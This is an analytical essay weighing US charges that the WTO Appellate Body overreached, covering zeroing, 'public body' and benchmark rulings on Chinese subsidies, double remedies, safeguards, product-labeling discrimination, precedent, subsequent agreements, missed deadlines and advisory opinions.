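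The United States called this a non sequitur in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the February 19, 2009, DSB Meeting* (2009). It argued that Article 17.6(ii) matters only when a measure is lawful on one reading and unlawful on another, so the rule would never change the outcome of a case if every permissible reading had to lead to the same result. It added that, under the Vienna Convention itself, the main rule of interpretation can leave a meaning "ambiguous".

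The United States has the stronger argument. A tribunal may find a proposed reading too weak to be permissible, but it must base that finding on the reading's merits, not just on a conflict with the reading the tribunal prefers.

A separate opinion in the same case makes the Appellate Body's position look even weaker. One unnamed member agreed with the result but called the definition of dumping "inchoate" (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, *The End of the Zeroing Debate?*, 2009). The member accepted that authorities must combine their comparisons in some way, since the agreement requires a margin for each known exporter. But the member thought it unclear whether they must combine all the results or only the positive ones, and found "arguments of substance" on both sides.

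The member nevertheless voted to uphold the ban, because "there must be an end to every great debate" and WTO members were entitled to rely on rulings they had adopted. The member also argued on legal grounds that dumping, the central concept of the agreement, could not be both exporter-specific and transaction-specific.

That would be a strong reason under an ordinary treaty, but under Article 17.6(ii) two conflicting readings can both be permissible. If each country applied one definition consistently, a panel could accept both countries' measures. Obligations would then differ somewhat from country to country, a drawback the negotiators seem to have accepted.

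Later arbitrators moved toward the American view. After the Appellate Body stopped working, Colombia and the European Union took a dispute over frozen fries to arbitration under a substitute appeal arrangement that the United States had not joined. The EU's submission, quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Frozen Fries Appeal* (2022), defended the Appellate Body's approach. The arbitrators departed from that approach in their December 2022 award. As Jung (2025) reports, they concluded that a permissible interpretation need not be "correct" or "final".

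Jung also notes the irony that in 2024 the US Supreme Court took a position close to the Appellate Body's earlier one on the Anti-Dumping Agreement. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, it stopped requiring American courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes, and held that only the best reading is permissible. However, the Anti-Dumping Agreement contains an express instruction to accept more than one reading, so the US argument does not depend on how US courts treat their own agencies.

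### Panels that disagreed

USTR counts five panels that rejected the Appellate Body's view of zeroing. The count is accurate but a little misleading. Two of the panels, in *US–Zeroing (EC)* and the Canadian lumber compliance case, disagreed with the reasoning the Appellate Body later adopted, but they reported before it had ruled on the calculations they were reviewing. The other three, in the Japanese and Mexican cases and in a case decided in April 2019, defied an existing ruling on the same point.

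The 2019 case (DS534) was again about Canadian lumber. Commerce had used "differential pricing", a statistical test for finding patterns of targeted dumping, and had then zeroed. The law firm WilmerHale's *WTO Panel Issues Mixed Decision in Softwood Lumber Dispute* (2019) notes that the panel did not treat earlier rulings as precedent. The panel disagreed with the 2016 majority and held that Commerce could zero under the targeted-dumping exception.

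According to USTR's *United States Prevails on “Zeroing” Again* (2019), the panel accepted the argument that a ban on zeroing would make the exception mathematically pointless. That argument holds only if the exporter's other sales stay in the calculation, and the 2016 majority had told authorities to leave them out. The panel therefore rejected the majority's wider account of the exception, not just its arithmetic. The United States lost part of the case, however, because the panel found that Commerce had wrongly combined price differences among buyers, regions and periods to find a single pattern.

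Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, praised the panel for having "the courage to stand up" to the Appellate Body. Canada appealed on June 4, 2019 (World Trade Scanner, *Canada Appeals Panel Report regarding US Dumping Duties on Canadian Lumber*, 2019). It argued that the panel had misread Article 2.4.2. It also argued that the panel had departed from earlier rulings without convincing reasons (antidumping.vn, *Canada officially appeals WTO panel report regarding US anti-dumping tariffs*, 2019).

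The Appellate Body still had enough members to hear cases when Canada appealed, but it lost its quorum that December, before deciding this one, because the United States had blocked appointments. The pending appeal kept the DSB from adopting the panel's report, so the US victory on zeroing had no legal effect. A case note, *United States—Anti-Dumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing Methodology to Softwood Lumber from Canada* (2020), listed the report as unadopted.

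### What the United States changed

Throughout these years, the United States objected to the rulings and also changed its practice, though slowly and no further than it had to.

| Calculation | First ruling against the US | US response |
|---|---|---|
| Average to average, in investigations | 2004 | Ended in early 2007 |
| Average to individual, in annual reviews | 2006 | Ended in most cases from April 2012 |
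| Average to individual, for targeted dumping | 2016 | Still in use in the 2017 lumber investigation |

The United States did not appeal a panel's October 2005 finding that average-to-average zeroing in investigations broke the agreement (US Department of Commerce, 2006). In March 2006, the US Department of Commerce proposed ending the practice, and it issued its final decision that December. It postponed the change after further talks with Congress, and the change took effect in early 2007.

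This left annual reviews, where Commerce continued to use zeroing. Hoekman and Wauters's *US Compliance with WTO Rulings on Zeroing in Anti-Dumping* describes how the Appellate Body found in May and August 2009 that the United States had still not complied with the rulings won by the European Communities and Japan. Both threatened to retaliate against American exports, according to *No More Zeroing?*, published by the American Society of International Law. On December 28, 2010, Commerce proposed to drop zeroing in reviews.

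The final rule came on February 14, 2012. The law firm Barnes Richardson explains in *Commerce Department to Eliminate Zeroing in AD Reviews* (2012) that it covered annual reviews, reviews for new exporters, and the "sunset" reviews that decide whether old duties should continue. The rule took effect on April 16, according to the US Department of Commerce (2012). Another firm, Faegre Drinker, warned in *An End to Zeroing* (2012) that the rule removed the practice only "in most cases". Commerce went on to use zeroing in targeted-dumping cases, including against Canadian lumber in 2017, a year after the Appellate Body had ruled against this use as well.

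Scholars disagree about why the litigation lasted so long. *Yet Another Nail in the Coffin of Zeroing*, a review of a dispute over Brazilian orange juice, puts much of the blame on the United States for reading each ruling as narrowly as it could and keeping zeroing wherever the facts differed slightly. But it also finds that the Appellate Body's case-by-case approach was costly. Ahn and Messerlin (2014) emphasize that the American system of setting final duties after import, and its complicated domestic procedure for carrying out WTO rulings, forced other governments to bring repeated complaints about essentially the same practice.

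Some members of Congress wanted to reverse the rulings through negotiation. The Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of US trade policy, reported that influential members had ruled out any deal in the Doha Round, the WTO's main trade negotiations of the 2000s, unless it allowed zeroing. But the governments that had won these cases had little reason to agree.

The United States therefore did not stop performing the treaty after the first adverse interpretation. It gave up zeroing in investigations within three years of losing the 2004 case and in most reviews within six years of the 2006 ruling, partly under threat of retaliation. But in 2019, Lighthizer still insisted that the United States had never agreed to a ban on zeroing and "never would".

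### Whether the charge of overreach holds

The charge is weakest for average-to-average comparisons in investigations. The word "all" gives the ban a clear basis in the text, and USTR itself acknowledges that the panels that favored zeroing made an exception for this method. The United States could still say that it did not intend such a rule, but the text its negotiators agreed to supports the ban.

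For transaction-to-transaction comparisons, the case for the ban is reasonable but weaker. The plural "export prices" only weakly supports an obligation to offset every result. The better argument is that allowing zeroing under an ordinary method would leave the targeted-dumping exception with little effect.

The ban is harder to justify in annual reviews. Prusa and Vermulst would have preferred the Appellate Body to rely on Article 9.3 alone, and think it overreached in finding zeroing contrary to the "fair comparison" rule. Article 9.3 supports the ban if a margin belongs to an exporter. But USTR has a good reply in Article 9.4(ii), which recognizes systems that charge duty sale by sale, against a normal value fixed in advance. Canada uses such a system, and it neither charges duty nor gives credit on sales at or above normal value. The Appellate Body answered that importers in such a system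 can claim a refund if they have paid more than the exporter's overall margin. Both readings seem tenable, and under Article 17.6(ii) that should have been enough for the United States to win.

The ban on zeroing to catch targeted dumping is the hardest to defend. The exception for targeted dumping has its own wording and purpose, one of the three Appellate Body members who heard the case thought the better reading allowed zeroing, and a later panel agreed with the dissent. Prusa and Vermulst suggested in 2009 that the Appellate Body might be overreaching on this method.

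A tribunal has to decide the case even when the text is unclear. This defends the turtle ruling well, but it is a weaker defense of the zeroing rulings. The negotiators had foreseen that the anti-dumping text would be unclear, and in Article 17.6(ii) they instructed tribunals to decide such cases in favor of the government imposing the duty. The Appellate Body's most questionable step was to interpret that instruction so narrowly that it could hardly ever apply.

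## Rulings on Chinese state companies, double duties and import surges

Besides zeroing, USTR makes five substantive complaints. Three concern anti-subsidy duties, mainly on Chinese goods, one concerns safeguards (temporary limits on import surges), and one concerns product regulations. The rule on permissible interpretations applies only to the Anti-Dumping Agreement, so in these disputes the Appellate Body only had to find the better reading, not show that the American one was untenable.

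### When a state company is a "public body"

The WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the Subsidies Agreement) lets a country charge an extra duty on subsidized imports that injure its industry. Under Article 1.1, a subsidy requires a "financial contribution", such as a grant, a loan or a supply of goods, from "a government or any public body". The contribution must also benefit the recipient. A private company's contribution counts only if the government "entrusts or directs" the company to make it.

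The agreement does not define "public body". Regulating for Globalization's *The Way the AB Has Approached WTO Case Law Is Not Helping* (2019) describes the traditional test as whether the government owns a majority of the company and whether this gives it effective control. China challenged the American version of this test in case DS379. The panel sided with the United States, but the Appellate Body reversed that ruling in March 2011 and defined a public body as an entity that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority".

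Suppose the Chinese government owns 70 percent of a steelmaker that sells cheap steel to a pipe factory, which exports to the United States. Under the American test, the steelmaker is a public body because the government controls it, so its sales are financial contributions. The US Commerce Department then only has to show that the price was too low.

Under the Appellate Body's test, state ownership alone does not make the steelmaker a public body. Commerce must also look at what the company does and how the state uses it. The steelmaker may be a public body if it carries out state industrial policy, for example by supplying favored industries under a government plan. If it simply sells steel for profit, it is not a public body, and its cheap steel is a subsidy only if the government told it to supply the pipe factory.

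In DS379, Commerce relied mainly on majority ownership to classify state-owned input suppliers as public bodies. The panel considered this "clear and highly indicative evidence of government control", according to *The "public body" enquiry in WTO disputes*, but the Appellate Body overturned the panel's finding. It upheld Commerce's finding that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies, though, because Commerce had evidence that Chinese law required them to lend in line with state industrial policy.

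USTR argues that "public" can mean belonging to the community, so a public body can be any entity the community controls through its government. It also argues that if a public body had to do what governments do, it would already be part of the government, and the words "or any public body" would add nothing. Finally, USTR argues that the rule's purpose supports its reading, because a grant uses the same public money whether a ministry or a state-owned company pays it.

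The Appellate Body relied more on the surrounding text, as Hart and Murrill explain. Article 1.1 uses "government" as a joint label for governments and public bodies, and the Appellate Body took this as a sign that the two share essential features. Under the same article, a "government" may direct a private body. If the label includes public bodies, they too must have the authority to direct private bodies, and an ordinary state-owned company lacks that authority. The Appellate Body also found support in the UN International Law Commission's draft articles on when a state is responsible for someone's conduct.

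Much of this reasoning depends on the joint label in parentheses. The panel had thought the label was only "a device to simplify the drafting", which seems at least as plausible. But the American reading was not the only reasonable one, since the clause on private bodies already covers a state-owned company that sells cheaply because the government orders it to. Hart and Murrill point out that neither side offered the tribunals a more nuanced alternative to its own definition.

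In this dispute the Appellate Body narrowed a treaty term, although complaints about overreach usually concern terms a tribunal has widened. The United States objected because a narrower definition of who can give a subsidy reduces importing countries' right to impose duties.

### How much the definition cost

USTR says the definition misses "a potentially vast number" of government-controlled companies. *What Is a 'Public Body' for the Purpose of Determining a Subsidy* accepts that the test created some uncertainty but doubts that it substantively narrowed the agreement's coverage. Chiang (2018) examined 45 US anti-subsidy orders against China in *Chinese State-Owned Enterprises and WTO's Anti-Subsidy Regime* and concluded that authorities could still find state-owned companies to be public bodies. One reason is the "facts available" rule, which lets an authority rely on other evidence when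 a government or company does not supply requested information.

Later cases made the test harder to predict. In 2014, in a dispute over Indian steel, the Appellate Body kept its definition but suggested that a government must "in fact" have exercised control over the company and its conduct. A panel in a Turkish case about pipes went further and required evidence that the government had used its control in the alleged subsidy itself. It also treated commercial behavior as a possible reason to find that a company was not a public body. USTR objects that a government could then shield a company from the rules by letting it do some ordinary business. The criticism is fair because the panel examined a particular transaction, while the treaty term describes a kind of entity.

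China asked for a still stricter test in DS437, a dispute over duties on solar panels, steel pipes and other products. It argued that Commerce had to show a "clear logical connection" between a company's government function and the specific sale or loan. All three Appellate Body members rejected this in *United States* (2019), the WTO's July 2019 report on US compliance. The majority explained, in a passage quoted by the Third World Network, that the inquiry concerns the entity, "its core characteristics, and its relationship with government". Once an entity qualifies as a public body, all its conduct counts as the government's.

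The American findings on public bodies therefore stood. They rested on a memorandum about the role of Chinese state companies, which Commerce wrote in response to its defeat in DS379, according to the WTO report. Commerce met the new test by collecting more evidence, and still concluded that the suppliers were public bodies. At least in cases about Chinese companies, the 2011 ruling burdened Commerce mostly by requiring more investigation.

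One of the three members agreed with this result but wrote separately to reject the test. This member called the 2011 definition "the original mistake", because governmental authority is only one way to be a public body, and blamed "undue emphasis on 'precedent'" for the continued use of a flawed definition. The member wrote that an entity should count as a public body if a government has the ability to control it, or its conduct, to convey financial value. This proposed test is close to the one the United States had defended since DS379.

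This complaint also had more support from other governments than any other in this group. USTR counts seven other members that criticized the definition when the DSB adopted the 2011 report: Argentina, Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Mexico and Turkey. Turkey later benefited from the definition when it brought the pipes case. In January 2020, the United States, Japan and the European Union said in a joint statement that the Appellate Body's interpretation undermined the subsidy rules.

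### Prices from outside China

Commerce must also show that the pipe factory received a benefit. Under Article 14(d) of the Subsidies Agreement, it must judge the price of the steel against "prevailing market conditions" in the country that provided it. Suppose the state-owned steelmaker charges $400 a ton, private Chinese mills charge $420, and mills abroad charge $600. The subsidy is $20 a ton measured against the private Chinese price and $200 a ton measured against the foreign price. Commerce prefers a foreign benchmark when it believes the Chinese state has pushed down steel prices throughout China.

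The text doesn't mention foreign benchmarks, and Hart and Murrill note that the idea is itself "a nontextual creation" that the United States first advocated. The Appellate Body accepted it in 2004, in a case about Canadian lumber. It reasoned that if a government dominates a market enough to distort private prices, comparing with those prices will hide the subsidy. The United States benefited from this flexible reading, and it objects to the conditions that the Appellate Body added later.

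In the 2014 Indian case, the Appellate Body held that an authority may discard a price only if it shows that government intervention distorted that price. It is not enough that a government entity charged the price or that the government is the main supplier. USTR calls this ruling circular because it could mean comparing a government's price with itself.

The 2019 compliance ruling in DS437 applied the requirement strictly. The majority held that Commerce had not adequately explained how Chinese intervention had distorted the prices of the particular inputs. The separate opinion dissented on this point, noting that Commerce had produced hundreds of pages on matters such as industrial plans, export restraints and state control over company appointments, and that the panel had dismissed them in a single paragraph. The majority said that an authority could use qualitative evidence, but in the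 dissenter's view the majority had in effect demanded a quantitative analysis of Chinese prices. Such an analysis may be impossible if the state has distorted every price in the market, because there would be no undistorted price for comparison.

It seems reasonable to require an authority to explain why it departs from home-market prices, because the treaty names that market. The dissenter's criticism of how the majority applied the requirement is harder to answer. USTR warns that the standard may be impossible to meet in an economy dominated by state companies, though it names no other government that shared this complaint. In January 2022, WTO arbitrators in the case ruled that China could retaliate against up to $645 million of trade a year.

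### Two duties for one subsidy

China also won a ruling in DS379 against "double remedies". The United States had long declined to use anti-subsidy duties against non-market economies. Commerce suddenly reversed this policy after Canada imposed such duties on Chinese goods (Ahn 2016, *International Decisions*). It then charged both anti-subsidy and anti-dumping duties on the same products.

The problem comes from how Commerce calculates dumping by companies in non-market economies. It does not trust their home prices, so it constructs a normal value from other data, such as costs in another country. Suppose a Chinese pipe would sell for 100 both at home and abroad, but a subsidy of 10 lowers both prices to 90.

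| | Using the home price | Using a constructed value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 90 | 100 |
| Export price | 90 | 90 |
| Anti-dumping duty | 0 | 10 |
| Anti-subsidy duty | 10 | 10 |
| Total duty | 10 | 20 |

With the constructed value, the importer pays 20 in duties for a subsidy of 10. The subsidy lowers the export price but not the constructed value, so it raises the dumping margin, and Commerce then charges for it again. The size of the overlap depends on how much the subsidy lowered the export price.

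The GATT bans charging both duties for "the same situation of dumping or export subsidization" but has no such ban for domestic subsidies, which a government gives whether or not the goods are exported. USTR also points out that the subsidies code from the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s expressly restricted the combination of duties at issue. Negotiators did not carry this restriction into the WTO agreement. The panel in DS379 found for the United States.

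The Appellate Body conceded that "an express prohibition is absent" for domestic subsidies. It relied instead on Article 19.3 of the Subsidies Agreement, which requires anti-subsidy duties "in the appropriate amounts in each case". It reasoned that a duty for the full subsidy could not be appropriate if an anti-dumping duty already offset part of that subsidy. The United States answered that Article 19.3 is about collecting duties, and that an amount is appropriate if it does not exceed the subsidy.

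The Appellate Body was right about the arithmetic, but this ruling looks more like gap-filling than the one on public bodies. The word "appropriate" is a weak basis for a detailed duty to investigate overlaps, especially after negotiators had dropped an express rule. USTR quotes three officials who had worked on the subsidy negotiations and accused the Appellate Body of "creating a new obligation". USTR does not name any other government that joined this criticism.

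USTR says that measuring a subsidy's effect on export prices may require complex economic analysis, and that the ruling appears to put the burden on the importing country. In 2014, a panel applied the ruling to 25 more US proceedings. Congress had already changed US law in March 2012, telling Commerce to reduce anti-dumping duties in new cases where it could show an overlap. Commerce later revised older duties, including those on solar cells and wind towers, according to a Federal Register notice (2015).

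### Import surges and "unforeseen developments"

Unlike the other trade remedies, a safeguard does not require the exporter to have done anything unfair. Article XIX of the GATT lets a country suspend a trade concession if imports surge "as a result of unforeseen developments" and the country's GATT obligations, and the surge causes or threatens serious injury to its producers. In a 1951 case, for example, GATT members accepted that American negotiators could not have foreseen how strongly a change in hat fashions would affect competition.

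The WTO's 1994 Agreement on Safeguards sets out more detailed rules and does not mention unforeseen developments, so the United States objected when the Appellate Body enforced this condition. In 2001, in a case that Australia and New Zealand brought over lamb, the Appellate Body held that a government must demonstrate unforeseen developments before it applies a safeguard, and must do so in the national authority's published report on its investigation.

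The ruling combines two steps, and the first is a sound reading of two texts together. WTO members kept Article XIX in force with its original wording, and the Safeguards Agreement sets rules for "those measures provided for in Article XIX". South Korea argued that negotiators would not have left an essential requirement out of the new agreement. There is some evidence for this view, because negotiators removed the clause from an early draft. But they kept the same words in the GATT, and leaving them out of the Safeguards Agreement did not repeal the GATT condition.

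In the second step, the Appellate Body filled a gap in the text. It admitted that Article XIX gives "no express guidance" on when, where or how a government must demonstrate unforeseen developments. It took the requirement of a published report from the Safeguards Agreement, where the requirement applies to the investigation of injury. In its summary, USTR accuses the Appellate Body of creating an "unforeseen developments" test, but its detailed argument is mostly about this second step. USTR argues that a government should have to defend itself on unforeseen developments only if another member challenges the safeguard.

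USTR also objects to the rules on causation. The Safeguards Agreement bars authorities from blaming imports for injury that other factors caused. The Appellate Body inferred from this that authorities must separate the effects of imports from those of other factors. USTR fears that this could require a precise mathematical division. However, authorities seem to need some way of separating causes to obey the text, and Hart and Murrill note that the United States did not criticize this finding when the Appellate Body first made it, in a 2000 case about wheat gluten.

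According to USTR, by February 2020 WTO tribunals had found against every challenged safeguard except an American one on Chinese tires, which relied on a special provision in China's terms of entry to the WTO rather than on the ordinary safeguard rules. *WTO Cases Brought by China against the United States* (2019), a list from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, records that the United States ended its steel safeguards in December 2003, a month after losing an appeal over them.

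This record supports USTR's claim that the requirements were severe, although exporters presumably challenged the weakest safeguards first. It does not show that the requirements were impossible to meet. In September 2021, a panel rejected China's challenge to a US safeguard on solar cells, including its claim about unforeseen developments. China appealed, but the Appellate Body had no members left to hear the case.

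### Product rules that burden imports

The last complaint concerns regulations that set the same rules for domestic and foreign goods but burden foreign goods more in practice. The GATT and the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade both require "treatment no less favourable" for imports. USTR says the Appellate Body turned this ban on discrimination into a ban on any "detrimental impact" on imports.

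The charge is only partly accurate. Under the technical barriers agreement, the Appellate Body also asked whether the harm came exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction. In 2012, it applied this test to US rules that required meat labels to show where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico complained that the rules gave American meatpackers a reason to stop buying foreign livestock, since using animals from only one country was the cheapest way to comply. The Appellate Body agreed, and it found that the distinction was not legitimate because producers had to record far more information than the labels gave consumers, a burden out of proportion to the benefit.

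USTR argues that this was a judgment about whether the regulation was well designed, which WTO members had never asked the tribunal to make. The Appellate Body answered that a rule can discriminate in its effects without mentioning origin, and that an uneven burden without adequate justification is a sign of discrimination. That is a reasonable way to detect hidden protectionism, but it means judges weigh the costs and benefits of national regulations.

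USTR's objection is stronger for the GATT, where the Appellate Body treated a detrimental impact as enough for a violation. The regulating government must then rely on the exceptions in Article XX, a closed list that does not expressly include aims such as informing consumers. A label could therefore be lawful under one agreement and unlawful under the other, although both use the same words. The European Union made a similar argument in defending its ban on seal products. The Appellate Body replied in 2014 that nobody had given it a concrete example of a legitimate aim that Article XX failed to cover. USTR says the United States had listed several in its written submission.

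The United States amended its meat labeling rules in 2013 and lost again. In December 2015, WTO arbitrators capped retaliation by Canada and Mexico at about $1 billion a year, and Congress repealed the labeling requirement for beef and pork later that month.

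## Precedent, advisory opinions and missed deadlines

The rulings on zeroing and state companies had effects beyond the disputes they settled. A WTO ruling formally binds only the parties to the case, but later panels usually followed the Appellate Body's interpretations, so a government that lost once could expect to lose again on the same point. The United States regarded this as lawmaking, and that objection underlies several of its procedural complaints.

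### "Cogent reasons"

Hart and Murrill explain that international tribunals often follow earlier decisions for the sake of stability, but international law has no doctrine of binding precedent that requires them to. The Appellate Body took a similar position in *Japan–Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), where it held that adopted panel reports did not bind later panels, although they created "legitimate expectations" and panels should take relevant ones into account. It also noted that the Marrakesh Agreement gives WTO members "exclusive authority" to adopt interpretations, and concluded that no such authority existed "by implication or inadvertence elsewhere".

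The issue returned in 2008 in *US–Stainless Steel (Mexico)*, after a panel refused to follow the Appellate Body's rulings against zeroing in annual reviews. Under Article 11 of the DSU, panels should make "an objective assessment of the matter". Mexico argued that the panel had breached this article by rejecting rulings on identical issues involving the same party, the United States, according to *The Arguments Before the Appellate Body on "Precedent" in U.S. - Stainless Steel (Mexico)* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2020).

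The Appellate Body answered that a tribunal should "resolve the same legal question in the same way" unless it has "cogent reasons" to do otherwise. It based this on Article 3.2 of the DSU, which describes the dispute system as a central element in giving world trade "security and predictability". It added that governments take past rulings into account when they write trade laws, and that panels would undermine coherent case law if they ignored Appellate Body rulings. It did not define "cogent reasons" or rule on whether the panel had breached Article 11.

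USTR points out that the phrase "cogent reasons" appears in no WTO agreement. Its main objection is that under Article IX:2 only the members can adopt binding interpretations. Three people decide a case after hearing from a handful of governments. If every later panel must follow their ruling, it has the effect of an authoritative interpretation without the members' consent.

The United States (2018) told the DSB that it had no objection to panels citing earlier rulings they found persuasive. It objected to panels following them out of duty, because this assumes that the Appellate Body finds the best reading the first time it considers a question. The United States called that assumption "contrary to experience and human nature".

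The two positions may be closer than they sound. Hart and Murrill cite commentators who think the 2008 statement only restated the existing expectation that panels would normally follow the Appellate Body. USTR counters that panels increasingly treated it as a rule, and that they invoked "cogent reasons" in 4 percent of their reports from 2008 to 2013 and 19 percent from 2014 to 2019. Panels did use the phrase more often, but these figures don't measure whether it changed results. In two of the five examples USTR gives, the panel was explaining why it agreed with another panel, not with the Appellate Body.

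The United States is right that the DSU contains no rule of precedent, but withdrawing the 2008 statement about "cogent reasons" would probably have changed little. A panel that departs from an Appellate Body ruling knows that the losing party can appeal to the Appellate Body. Even before the 2008 statement, the Appellate Body had reversed panels that departed from its rulings on zeroing. Governments had chosen to create a permanent appeals tribunal, and any such tribunal that sticks to its views will discourage panels from departing from them.

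The facts of Mexico's case also strongly supported the argument from predictability. The United States had already lost to the European Communities and Japan over its use of zeroing in annual reviews. If each new panel had been free to decide the question afresh, every exporting country might have had to argue the same point separately, and some would have lost.

### Committee decisions as guides to meaning

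The American complaint that comes closest to alleging informal treaty change concerns two 2012 cases. In both, the Appellate Body treated decisions that governments had agreed on, but had not adopted under Article IX:2, as "subsequent agreements", which are later agreements about a treaty's meaning that count under the Vienna Convention.

In *US–Clove Cigarettes*, Indonesia challenged an American ban on flavored cigarettes. The ban covered clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, but not menthol ones. Indonesia also argued that the ban took effect too soon. Article 2.12 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires a "reasonable interval" between the publication of a product regulation and its entry into force, so that foreign producers can adapt. The United States had allowed three months. The agreement does not specify a length, but at a 2001 ministerial meeting in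 Doha, WTO members had agreed that the phrase normally meant at least six months.

The Appellate Body accepted that the Doha decision was not an authoritative interpretation, because the ministers had acted without the council recommendation that Article IX:2 requires. But it held that the decision was a subsequent agreement, because the members had adopted it after the treaty and it expressed an agreement on the meaning or application of a treaty provision. The Appellate Body therefore used the decision to read "reasonable interval" as normally at least six months, and found the United States in breach.

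A month later, the Appellate Body applied the same reasoning to a committee decision in *US–Tuna II*. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its "dolphin-safe" labels on a standard from a regional conservation agreement. The standard counted as international only if the body behind it was "open" to all WTO members. The Appellate Body interpreted "open" using principles for standard-setting that the WTO's committee on product standards had adopted in 2000. It concluded that the regional body was not open, because countries could join only by invitation. The United States won this point but lost the case on other grounds.

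USTR still objects to the reasoning, which it traces to a 2008 ruling on bananas in which the Appellate Body likened an Article IX:2 interpretation to a subsequent agreement. In 2012 the Appellate Body reversed the comparison and held that members could also make subsequent agreements outside Article IX:2. USTR regards this as a way around the members' own procedure. A government might agree to a committee paper as practical guidance, without the scrutiny it would give to a binding interpretation, and a tribunal might later use the paper against it. In 2018, in a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, a panel took the idea further and treated a ministerial declaration as a subsequent agreement on how to read every provision of the TRIPS agreement.

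In its defense, the Appellate Body said that the two instruments have different legal effects. An Article IX:2 interpretation settles the meaning for all members, while a subsequent agreement is one of several things an interpreter weighs under the Vienna Convention. Hart and Murrill note that the United States itself had acknowledged in the clove case that the Doha decision was potentially relevant under that convention.

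The distinction is sound in theory, but precedent weakens it. Once the Appellate Body has used a ministerial decision to read "reasonable interval" as six months, and later panels follow that ruling, six months becomes the rule in practice for everyone. Hart and Murrill also suggest that the American complaint is more coherent when combined with the complaint about precedent.

Even so, the clove ruling seems fair. All the members, including the United States, had agreed on six months for that exact phrase, so the judges did not invent the number. The United States can object only that it had not agreed to the number's legal effect. The tuna ruling is easier to criticize, because the committee had written general principles for standard-setting bodies rather than defining the treaty's terms. In both cases, though, the Appellate Body relied on texts that governments had adopted by consensus,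 which weakens the charge that it disregarded their wishes.

### Where the text favors the United States

The complaint about missed deadlines has the clearest basis in the text of the DSU. Under Article 17.5, "in no case shall the proceedings exceed 90 days".

According to USTR, the Appellate Body decided 101 appeals between 1996 and its 2011 ruling on American safeguards against Chinese tires. It finished 87 within the 90-day limit and obtained the parties' consent to exceed it in the other 14. In the tire case it took 104 days without both parties' consent. The United States won that case but still protested, and Japan, Australia, Chile, Argentina, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised similar concerns.

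| Period | Average length of an appeal |
|---|---|
| Before the 2011 tire case | About 90 days |
| After the change in 2011 | About 133 days |
| Appeals filed from May 2014 to February 2017 | 149 days |

These averages exclude the exceptionally large disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing. USTR found that the Appellate Body had not finished any appeal on time since May 2014.

The Appellate Body blamed its missed deadlines on complex cases and a shortage of staff. These are good reasons to ask governments for more time or money, but they do not change the deadline. USTR also thinks the Appellate Body could have saved time by deciding fewer issues.

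The American position has its own weakness, because Article 17.5 makes no exception for delays that the parties accept. Before 2011, the parties in at least ten appeals, sometimes including the United States, signed letters that "deemed" a late report to be on time. Hart and Murrill infer that the United States may have objected more to the lack of consultation than to the delay. But a tribunal that asks the parties for more time still acknowledges that the deadline applies to it.

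In September 2019, after a ruling on Ukrainian duties on Russian fertilizer, the United States went further and told the DSB that a late report was not an "Appellate Body report" and that reverse consensus therefore did not apply to it. On that theory, a losing government could have blocked any late report, and by then nearly all reports were late. The United States nevertheless joined in adopting the fertilizer ruling.

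The text also supports the United States on expired measures. Under Article 19.1, a tribunal that finds a breach "shall recommend" that the government correct it. The Appellate Body held that panels had discretion if the government had repealed the measure during the case, and it saw "an obvious inconsistency" in telling a government to fix a law that no longer existed. This is sensible in many cases, but a complainant needs the recommendation before it can seek permission to retaliate, so without one a government could withdraw a measure during the case and bring it back later. Hart and Murrill see a tension in the American position, because a recommendation about an expired law might itself be unnecessary to resolve the dispute.

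The United States also has the better argument that the Appellate Body should not have reviewed panels' readings of national laws, though this is a closer question. Article 17.6 limits appeals to "issues of law" and the panel's "legal interpretations". To decide whether a country's law breaks a treaty, a tribunal must first work out what the law does, and international tribunals generally treat that step as a question of fact. The Appellate Body nevertheless interpreted national laws for itself. In a 2002 case about trademarks confiscated by Cuba, for example, it made its own interpretation of an American statute, although it mostly agreed with the panel's.

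USTR counts at least ten times that panels treated the meaning of national law as fact, and lists eleven other WTO members that argued the same in their own disputes, including China, India and the European Union. The best reply is that the two steps are hard to separate when the dispute depends on how a law operates. Hart and Murrill find that the Appellate Body was inconsistent and sometimes declined to review a panel's account of national law. They think this suggests error more than a plan to expand its powers.

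### Where the answer depends on the tribunal's role

The Appellate Body also reviewed how panels had handled evidence. It reasoned that whether a panel had made the "objective assessment" required by Article 11 was a legal question. In 1998 it said it would intervene only for an "egregious error" that cast doubt on the panel's good faith. By 2011 it was asking whether the panel had given a "reasoned and adequate" explanation, a much easier standard for an appellant to meet. Governments then raised more of these claims, and the Appellate Body itself complained about the added work.

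USTR replies that Article 11 uses the word "should" for what panels do, which creates no duty for the Appellate Body to enforce. It adds that the Appellate Body treated this "should" as binding, but not the "shall" in its own deadline. That criticism is fair, but USTR's reading would apparently leave no remedy against a panel that ignored the evidence. Some review of the facts seems reasonable in an appeals system with no other safeguard, although the looser standard is hard to reconcile with an appeal limited to law.

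The disagreement over advisory opinions is about whether a tribunal should settle only the dispute in front of it or also explain the law for future cases. Under Article 3.7 of the DSU, the dispute settlement system aims "to secure a positive solution to a dispute". In 1997 the Appellate Body itself wrote that the DSU did not encourage tribunals to "make law" beyond what a case required.

USTR's best-known example is *Argentina–Financial Services*, decided in 2016. Panama complained that Argentina discriminated against service companies from countries that did not share tax information. The panel found that these companies' services were "like" those of other suppliers, a precondition for discrimination. The Appellate Body reversed this finding, so no breach remained. It then wrote 46 more pages on Panama's other arguments, because they had "implications for the interpretation" of the services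 agreement.

The Appellate Body had some textual support for continuing. Article 17.12 requires it to "address each of the issues raised" in an appeal, and Panama had raised these. USTR answers that a tribunal can address an issue by explaining that it need not decide it. That reading is reasonable, and the Appellate Body had often done this, but the word "address" does not settle which reading is correct. Hart and Murrill add that the American complaint relies on the common-law distinction between the reasoning that decides a case and a judge's side remarks, which international law does not necessarily share.

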